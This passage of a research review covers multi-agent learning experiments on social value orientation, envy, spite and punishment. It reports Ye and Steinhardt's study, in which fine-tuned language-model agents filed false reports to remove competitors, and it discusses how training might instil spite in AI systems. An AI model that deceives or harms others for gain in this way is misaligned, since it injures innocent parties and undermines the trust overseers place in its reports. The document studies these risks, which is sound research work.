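| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 (0.76) | 1,938.5 (0.87) |

In HarvestPatch, populations made up entirely of altruists earned the most, but their rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average social value orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as the all-altruist populations, and their rewards were far more equal.

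A few rich agents can raise a population's total return, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, this averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (*p* < 0.001). In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (*p* = 0.020).

The collective returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, not for one group of five. Their averages over all the mixed populations, divided by 30, are 26.7 and 15.1, which are close to these medians. If the returns are totals for all 30 agents, a group of five earned about a sixth of each figure in the table.

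### Why identical altruists split into givers and takers

Even if every agent wants the others to have all the reward, some agents must eat the apples for there to be any reward. McKee and colleagues found that most agents left the reward to others, while a few specialized in accepting it. They treat this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. An equality of 0.29 is roughly what would result if nine of the 30 agents divided everything evenly and the other 21 got nothing.

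The formula helps to explain why this split lasts. Suppose one agent in a HarvestPatch group eats all the apples, 0.26 per step, which is about what these groups collected. A giver then sees the other four agents average 0.065 apples per step. If it starts eating a little, each apple brings it 1 point but adds about 3 points of penalty (with *w* at 0.2 and angles in radians), so it does better by not eating. The taker already observes an angle of 0°, the furthest possible from its target when rewards are positive, so another apple earns it 1 point and adds no penalty.

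Fixed roles work badly when the groups keep changing. With nine takers among 30 agents, about one in seven random groups of five would contain no taker, and its apples would go uneaten. In Cleanup, a group of only takers would have nobody to clean the river.

### Diversity or a better target

McKee and colleagues credit diversity with preventing this split, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They trained no uniform population at an average angle of 75°, where the mixed populations did best. The two kinds of population had similar results at 45°, the only average angle they share. Both collected almost nothing in Cleanup, and the mixed populations' lead in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation among them.

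A target of 75° could reduce the split even without diversity. An agent with this target that eats nothing while others eat observes an angle of 90°, which is above its target. Eating therefore lowers its penalty until the others average 3.7 times its own reward. Testing a population in which every agent has a 75° target would show how much of the benefit comes from the target rather than from diversity.

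Some evidence suggests that diversity itself helps. In HarvestPatch, among populations with high average social value orientation angles, those with more varied angles had slightly higher median returns (*p* = 0.030 for the interaction). The same interaction was not significant in Cleanup (*p* = 0.30).

Differences between agents can also help when no agent values another's reward. In simulations from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), purely selfish populations could escape mutual defection if their members learned at different speeds. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mixed ordinary learners with learners that take account of how their partners learn. With enough of the second kind, the whole population moved towards hunting together in a stag hunt.

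Orientation did predict behaviour within a population. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, an agent with a target orientation 15° higher than another's cleaned about 25 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets also started cleaning while there were still apples to eat. In HarvestPatch, these agents more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents.

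McKee and colleagues say little about harm beyond the selfish agents' early burst of fines. They don't report how often agents in any population used the beam at the end of training, or how beam use varied with orientation, so it is unknown whether the less prosocial agents in a mixed population fired more or whether the successful populations relied on fines.

Selfish agents in Cleanup kept firing occasionally, but perhaps less often than once every five episodes. If their −9.9 is a total for 30 agents instead of five, it corresponds to about one hit every 31 episodes when nobody eats.

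### Training with varied partners

Madhushani and colleagues used a wider mixture, with angles from −15° upwards. These agents varied more than selfish agents trained in the same way, both in the tokens they held when they met a partner and in the mushrooms they ate.

They then stopped these agents from learning and trained a new selfish agent with them as partners. For comparison, they trained another new agent with the selfish agents. Both new agents then played with unfamiliar partners, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or retaliated. In the table, a method would score 1 if it had the best result in every test and 0 if it had the worst in every test.

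| Game | Trained with varied orientations | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners clearly helped only in Stag Hunt, where the gain was just 0.02, based on three training runs. The new agent had learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, experience with varied partners taught it the opposite, to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators. This response earns the agent the highest payoff but lowers a cooperative partner's payoff from 3 to 2.

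In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent always defected. Its training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so defecting never provoked retaliation during training, but many of the test partners did retaliate. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why training with selfish partners gave a better score, since those agents always defected too.

Apart from the orange mushrooms that agents with low or negative angles ate, they report nothing on aggression.

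### Varying each agent's orientation

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, did get agents to retaliate. At the start of each episode, he changed the agents' orientations by dividing them into random groups whose members shared reward in random proportions. Each agent received only a noisy report of who shared with whom, and some reports were more reliable than others. An agent that was unsure whether its partner shared reward with it had to judge by the partner's actions.

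Baker then tested the agents with no sharing and no uncertainty, so each played only for its own reward. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. The cooperation depended on private information, since agents also ended up defecting when both received the same noisy reports.

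In a three-player version, the agents considered how they had seen a stranger treat others when deciding how to treat it. Baker reports, without giving data, that this use of reputation emerged "much more stably" when some agents benefited from others' losses during training. Perhaps remembering past behaviour matters more when some partners are hostile.

In Oasis, a survival game for three agents with enough food for two, the same training reduced deaths but concentrated them on one agent. Agents can attack each other, and one that dies loses 100 points and stays out of the game for 100 steps. Among selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Baker's agents earned more on average, but one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed a team and kept it away from the food.

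No agent in this experiment ever placed a negative weight on another's reward. The pair gained food by excluding the third agent, so this was harm for gain. Average reward rose and total deaths fell while one agent bore nearly all the harm, which is a reason to report harm separately for each agent.

Baker's method also produced high collective returns in Harvest and Cleanup, but he gives no figures for fines in those games.

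### Letting evolution choose the orientation

Researchers chose the agents' orientations in all the experiments above. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let them evolve in a population of 50 agents playing Harvest and Cleanup in groups of five. A small neural network turned all five agents' smoothed rewards into an extra reward for each agent. Networks that did well spread through the population with small random changes.

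When each agent had its own network and each network spread according to its agent's return, cooperation did not emerge in Cleanup and improved only moderately in Harvest. A network that makes an agent clean for others lowers that agent's return, so the network is less likely to spread.

Two changes solved this problem. One grouped cooperative agents together, so that they benefited from each other's efforts. The other gave all five players in an episode the same network and selected networks by the group's total return. Both did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion. The grouping rule had a weakness in Harvest, where Wang and colleagues counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than average, so an agent that others had fined heavily would also count as cooperative.

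The networks that evolved for Cleanup mostly rewarded agents when others did well. Those for Harvest had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think helped stop agents from over-harvesting. With such weights, another agent's apple could raise an agent's reward when the group has eaten little and lower it when the group has eaten a lot. Even so, agents with these shared networks fined each other less in Harvest than agents with individual networks did.

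Agents can group by cooperativeness only if they can see who cooperates, and this information can also help exploiters. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes simulations with two language-model agents of each of four moral types. When agents could see each other's types, those that helped everyone survived in four of eight runs, and those that favoured their kin survived in six. When types were hidden, the agents that helped everyone survived in all four runs, and those that favoured their kin survived in two. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

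### A selfish or hostile minority

A selfish agent in a prosocial group can do well without attacking anyone. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a test of this in Cleanup, in which Hughes and colleagues prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. A lone non-cleaner among four cooperators earned more than an agent in a group of five cooperators.

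In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) counted how often each agent fired in groups that mixed selfish and prosocial agents. They linked agents in a network and had each one add certain neighbours' rewards to its own. In one five-agent Harvest group, three agents were allies who valued each other's reward, and the other two were selfish. The selfish agents fired more than the allies and collected more apples, but one ally fired about three times as often as the other two allies. In Cleanup, only allies cleaned, while the selfish agents ate.

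When agents valued all their neighbours, those with the most neighbours were usually among the most frequent users of the beam in Harvest, while earning the least. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment that protects the group's apples. The reward formula partly supports this interpretation in the network where one agent was linked to all four others. Each time that agent hit another, its own subjective reward fell by 51 points, so a hit could only benefit it by changing later behaviour. But they counted shots without reporting whom they hit or what the target had done, so some of these shots may have been mistakes.

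Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 agents that chose their partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types. Four of the types were antisocial, including one rewarded for defecting and one rewarded for lowering the pair's total payoff.

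When the majority learned from the pair's total payoff, or from a reward for cooperating, about 70% of players cooperated by the end. Eleven of the 16 agents (69%) in these populations were prosocial types, so defection does not seem to have spread far beyond the other five. Every population Tennant and colleagues trained included antisocial agents, so the damage these agents did can't be measured directly.

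A majority of prosocial agents did worse under a narrower rule that subtracted 5 points of reward for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. They learned to choose known defectors as partners, because they couldn't break the rule with them, and then cooperated. The hostile agents harmed them and earned especially high payoffs in this population.

None of these experiments put a strongly envious or competitive agent with a fining beam into an otherwise prosocial group. The single envious agent in Harvest had selfish companions, and its fines helped because those companions were over-harvesting. In a group that already harvests sparingly, the same agent would have little over-harvesting to deter but would still fine whoever was ahead. It might find the most targets among uniform altruists, whose rewards were the most unequal.

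The linear SVO formula gives a rough prediction of how a competitive agent would fare in a prosocial group. Suppose one agent at −45° joins four at 45°, with each agent's own reward counted at full value. The competitive agent gains 11.5 in subjective reward each time it attacks another agent with a fine, whoever the target is. It loses about 50 if another agent fines it in return, so its attacks would be unprofitable if one in four led to retaliation. A prosocial agent loses 13.5 in subjective reward by fining the competitive agent, but preventing one attack on a random member of the group saves it about 22 on average. The prosocial agents would therefore have reason to retaliate if each fine prevented at least one attack.

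Prosocial agents trained without hostile members in their group may never learn to aim the beam at a defector. Baker warns that there is no guarantee how agents that have only met cooperative partners will respond to a defector.

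## Whether trained punishment amounts to spite, and whether deterrence needs envy

The case for calling envious agents spiteful rests on four premises:

1. A penalty for being behind makes other agents' losses rewarding in some states.
2. Training turns this incentive into a policy of harming agents that are ahead.
3. The policy persists after the penalty is gone, with new partners, or where punishing deters nothing.
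4. An agent with such a disposition is spiteful.

The first premise follows from the formula that Hughes and colleagues introduced and Demir and colleagues also use, in which an agent regains α/(*N* − 1) of subjective reward for each point that a richer agent loses. Learning depends on comparisons between actions, so raising subjective reward from −15 to 0 is as much of an improvement as raising it from 0 to 15. The premise therefore holds even if one objects that the agent gets relief and not pleasure because the envy term only ever subtracts.

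The evidence for the second premise is the policing in Harvest and the destruction in Take apples. Take apples is the clearer case, because the richer agent is the only possible target. But training with envy produces this policy only in some games, even when agents have an incentive to learn it. Policing in Harvest failed to develop when the envy penalty came late, and the low-reward agents in Demir and colleagues' experiment stopped moving, although they had a strong reason to attack.

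### Whether the habit would last

Only one of the three claims in the third premise has direct support. In Take apples, agents harmed a richer agent when there was nothing to deter, but the envy term was still in place. No published experiment seems to have trained envious agents, then removed the envy term or replaced their partners, and counted the harm that followed.

If training continued without the envy term, the agent would probably stop firing, because each shot would still take a point from it and bring it nothing. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents learned to stop for that reason. If training ended instead, the agent would probably keep firing in scenes like those where firing used to increase its reward. But any agent keeps its learned behavior once training ends, so this alone would not show that the agent values anyone's loss.

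A better test would resume training without the envy term and count the episodes until the agent fires no more often than an agent that was never envious. It would also need agents that had learned to fire for another reason, such as a temporary bonus for each hit, to separate the effect of envy from the effect of practice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two views of training that lead to different predictions. On the first view, motives that form early shape the agent's final goals, so removing envy late in training might leave its effects in place. On the second, the final goals depend only on what the training objective rewards and what kinds of solution the model tends to learn, so removing envy should also remove its effects if training continues for long enough.

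### Spite or a smaller gap

The fourth premise depends on what the envious agent values. Suppose an agent with an α of 5 and no guilt trails its only rival by 3 points, and can either eat 3 more apples or destroy 3 of the rival's. Eating is worth 18 to it (3 for the apples and 15 for closing the gap), while destroying is worth 15. The agent would rather catch up, and it harms the rival only when that is easier. This suggests that the rival's loss is a means to a smaller gap. But the agent would give up reward to cause that loss even if nobody's behaviour changed, as a spiteful agent would. It isn't clear from the Center's definition of spite which description is right.

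The trained policy may also differ from the formula. In Harvest with equal agents, the agent who is ahead has usually just over-harvested. An agent could therefore learn to fire at whoever is ahead, which looks like envy, or at whoever has stripped an area, which looks like retribution, and earn much the same reward. Testing the agent in a group with unequal rewards would show which policy it had learned.

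Another objection comes from a study of reputation rather than envy. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* adds a penalty based on how much an agent contributes compared with others. By the end of training, this penalty was small relative to the reward from the game. The paper concludes that the penalty had helped the group discover how to clean rather than giving agents a pure taste for altruism. Envy might likewise help a group discover policing without giving anyone a taste for harm.

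The analogy is weak for two reasons. First, a penalty can be small because the agent acts on it successfully, and an agent that fines everyone who gets ahead is seldom behind for long. Second, Take apples has no better group outcome to discover, and destroying the apples is worthwhile only because of the envy term. On a broad reading of the definition, Take apples therefore supports calling the reward rule spiteful under some conditions, but it doesn't show that the agent would remain spiteful without the rule.

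### Four routes to spite in training

Researchers add an envy term deliberately, but the Center on Long-Term Risk is more concerned with spite that nobody intended, and describes four ways training might select for it.

Spite can serve as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they are more likely to give in to its demands, so it may do better in training than an agent that backs down. The Center expects this pressure toward spite in games like Chicken, where one player's aggression makes aggression less worthwhile for the other. In models of this process, selection favors such preferences only when other agents can see them.

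Spite can also directly improve an agent's rank. Suppose developers keep whichever of two agents has more points, and the first has 10 while the second has 12. If the first fires the fining beam at the second, they end with 9 and −38, and the developers keep the first. If the developers judged each agent by its own score instead of by rank, firing would count against the first agent. An envy term has a similar effect to selection by rank because it builds the comparison between agents into the reward.

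Models that learn from people can acquire spite by imitation, since people often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. The remaining route to spite is faulty generalization. An agent might learn to punish where punishment deters, then also punish where it doesn't. The Center suggests that disproportionate revenge in people could have a similar origin.

One of its examples is a policy called grim trigger, under which an agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then punishes it forever. If all agents cooperate during training, they never punish each other. An agent that would punish for one round therefore receives exactly the same rewards as one that would punish forever, so training cannot select against the harsher one. The Center adds that a simple desire to punish may be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment is useful.

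Random exploration makes this less likely in small games. If each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a 100-round game has about an 87% chance of at least one defection, and a player using grim trigger would then lose a lot of reward. The worry applies more to training with little exploration, or to provocations too rare for exploration to produce.

### Whether agents without spite invite exploitation

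The Center wants agents that still punish, but do so to deter bad behaviour rather than because they want to harm the wrongdoer. It also acknowledges that reducing spite carries a risk, because rivals may offer worse deals to an AI system they think is less spiteful. This would be a real loss if the system shares human values.

The Center gives two reasons to think there is little risk that making a system less spiteful will leave it open to harmful exploitation. First, rivals may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have already committed to a course of action, and in either case reducing its spite would change their behaviour little. Second, the Center expects its measures to matter most when alignment has failed, and people don't need to protect a misaligned system from exploitation.

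The first reason is weaker when rivals learn by trial and error. A selfish agent in Cleanup can exploit its partners without any beliefs about their preferences, once it learns that nobody fines it for staying in the orchard. But this is an argument for being able to punish, which doesn't require envy or spite.

### Retaliation and feuds

Envy can also make deterrence fail, because a fine gives its target a reason to fire back. Suppose agent A has 0 points and agent B has 3, and both are envious, with the α of 5 and β of 0.05 used earlier. The table applies the formula to their point totals and assumes that each agent considers only its next shot.

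| Stage | Points (A, B) | Who is behind | Gain in subjective reward from firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3 | A, by 3 | 11.7 for A |
| After A fires | −1, −47 | B, by 46 | 228.9 for B |
| After B fires | −51, −48 | A, by 3 | 11.7 for A |

After two shots, A is 3 points behind, as at the start, and each agent has lost 51 points. Nothing in the formula ends the feud. Agents that foresaw the reply might not start it, and smoothed rewards would weaken it as old fines fade. A selfish target would not fire back just to get even, which may help explain why one envious agent among four selfish ones could police Harvest. A feud would also fit the one disastrous run that Mohamed and colleagues' averages imply, but the team did not record who fired at whom.

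Retaliation need not escalate. The Gemini agent that Yao and colleagues studied, for example, stopped retaliating as soon as its rival cut production.

### Deciding whom to punish without envy

One alternative is to reward agents for punishing defectors. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested this with groups of five learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points to take 3 from another. The game's rules defined which punishments were just and gave agents a bonus for punishing a defector.

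With a bonus of 7, an agent still lost 3 points overall by punishing a defector. Agents didn't learn to punish and the groups didn't cooperate, even when agents had public reputations and could choose their partners. With a bonus of 12, an agent gained 2 points overall by punishing a defector. As one would expect, selfish learners then punished defectors, and every kind of group learned to cooperate.

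Even then, agents needed time to learn whom to punish. When they could punish only their own partners, they often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They later learned to punish only defectors. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350, and punishment then became rare. In groups without partner choice, this led to small cycles in which agents punished less, some began to defect again, and punishment returned.

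Groups where outsiders did the punishing cooperated more but never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least. These groups had twice as many chances to punish by mistake, and each mistaken punishment takes 13 points from the group, while a just one takes 1 point after the bonus is included.

Rules set from outside can also help agents learn about delayed harm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous but slow to take effect. Agents did better when eating it was taboo, meaning that others punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn to punish violations and obey the rules, with better results in the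 middle stages of learning. The 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can improve a group's welfare indirectly, by teaching its members to enforce and follow rules in general. The group therefore benefits partly from punishing agents for behaviour that hurts nobody.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let a group of agents develop its own rules. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, its choice counts as disapproval if it fires and approval if it doesn't. Each agent trains a classifier network on everyone's choices to predict from the scene whether the group would disapprove. The agent receives a small reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping otherwise.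 An agent therefore punishes whatever the group has punished before, regardless of who is ahead.

They tested this in two games where agents had to agree on what work to do as well as share it. In one, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster when there was more of it. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. In the other, a version of Cleanup, apples grew only if agents concentrated on one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour showed its most recent work, so free riders were easy to spot. One zap froze its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it for another 25 steps.

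Total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting losses from zaps. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in Cleanup, so the improvement came from how agents used zaps. In the berry game, zaps increasingly favoured agents that planted the most common colour. But the method can also reinforce a bad convention. In some runs, the group settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

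The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When it kept learning, the group's reward rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned from accidental punishments of cooperators, or forgotten how to judge misbehaviour that no longer occurred. If forgetting was the cause, the untested threat in the Center's example might also fade, because agents never carry it out.

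None of these methods uses envy, but the bonuses for punishing raise a similar problem. An agent that earns 2 points for punishing a defector will do so even on the last round, and will keep punishing a defector that never changes. The bonus depends on the act of punishing rather than the target's loss, so the agent would earn just as much from a beam that did no damage. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could easily mistake this for retribution.

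### Punishment that stops when it fails

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids such bonuses with a fixed punishment procedure. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The agent counts an action as a defection if the network gives that action more than an equal share of the probability, and it fines worse defections more heavily. It also tracks how often its target defects. Its probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defections.

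The maximum fine in Coins was 1.1, slightly more than the 1 point a player gains by taking the other's coin, and the punisher lost the same amount as the target. An envious agent would never impose such a fine, because it benefits from punishing only when the target loses more than it does. Yet the players stopped taking each other's coins, and their total reward before fines was 24.6, compared with 0.01 when an untrained network chose what to punish.

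The adjustment that reduces ineffective punishment made almost no difference when these agents trained together, since they soon had little to punish. Against scripted opponents that always defected, agents using the full method punished less and less, while agents without the adjustment continued to punish often. The method also limits feuds, because its network learns from rewards before fines are deducted and so doesn't treat being fined as a defection.

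However, a rival that keeps defecting for long enough will eventually go unpunished. The Center's worry about exploitation applies here, since a spiteful agent would keep punishing and so could make a more credible threat. Tang and colleagues did not train an opponent to exploit this. They also define defection by its effect on the agent's own reward, so an agent could treat ordinary competition for a berry as defection.

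### Reports as weapons

Punishment can harm innocent agents without envy or spite. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language models compete as social media marketers, chatbot services and fishing businesses. The models could report each other for breaking rules, and under the simplest system, any report removed its target from the competition. The researchers made half the agents "bad". Depending on the version, they fine-tuned these agents on unrelated bad advice and insecure code, prompted them to win at all costs, or prompted them to abuse the reporting system.

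The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often and, in the marketing and chatbot settings, filed many false reports. Good agents in those settings were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors, so they were harming others for gain. In the fishing game, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Removing an agent that overfished protected the shared stock, so honest reporting served their own interests.

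Ye and Steinhardt then compared ways to decide which reports to believe. In one, a small language model checked each report, and a stricter version also removed anyone whose report failed. Their reputation systems instead gave less weight to reports from agents with a record of false ones. In the most robust system, each new false report counted more heavily against an agent than the last. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and if the penalty factor is 3, one false report lowers it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6.

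The table shows how well each system removed bad agents while sparing good ones when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| How the system treats reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
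| Weighs reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The system with growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Removing false reporters worked best in several cases where prompts encouraged abuse, but did worse than chance among chatbots because honest agents sometimes made mistakes too. All the systems depend on a rulebook and a checker that recognizes violations. Envy plays no part in the decision because someone else defines bad behaviour.

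### Language models that can pay to punish

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model play the common-project game from Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city experiment, with and without its punishment stage. Nobody told the models whom to punish. In the table, a positive targeting slope means that players who contributed more received more punishment.

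| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. In the human experiment that Teo uses for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens. Three of the models punished generous players more, and only the largest clearly favoured punishing players who gave little.

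Envy can't explain the punishment of generous players, because everyone receives the same amount from the project and a player who contributes more ends the round with less. Revenge is also a poor explanation, because the punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. Teo argues that these models target the most conspicuous contributor from the first round. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in round one. The models may have misunderstood the task, for example by treating punishment points as a reward and assigning more of them to players who had contributed more. The targeting also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so these results are weak evidence of any stable motive.

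When language models write their own rules, they seem reluctant to have members pay to punish each other. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose and vote on rules in a grid game, a common-project game and a trading game. No group proposed this kind of punishment in any of the 30 runs. Niranjani and colleagues say the groups never proposed punishment at all, but one of their own examples is a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so the groups did consider other sanctions. Only the common-project game is described as letting agents pay specifically to punish, so the most relevant evidence is its ten runs.

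Agents had a reason to avoid spending tokens on punishment, because an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds of the common-project game. Punishing could also push a rival into last place, but a general rule to punish would have required members to spend tokens even when this put them at risk of removal.

An automated search that wrote rules from outside the group did produce rules with punishment, which required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups under these rules scored 0.472 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. The measure doesn't directly count tokens lost to punishment, so the higher score doesn't show that these groups ended up richer. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the rules still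 required agents to contribute and to punish those who refused. Groups under these rules then scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that wrote their own.
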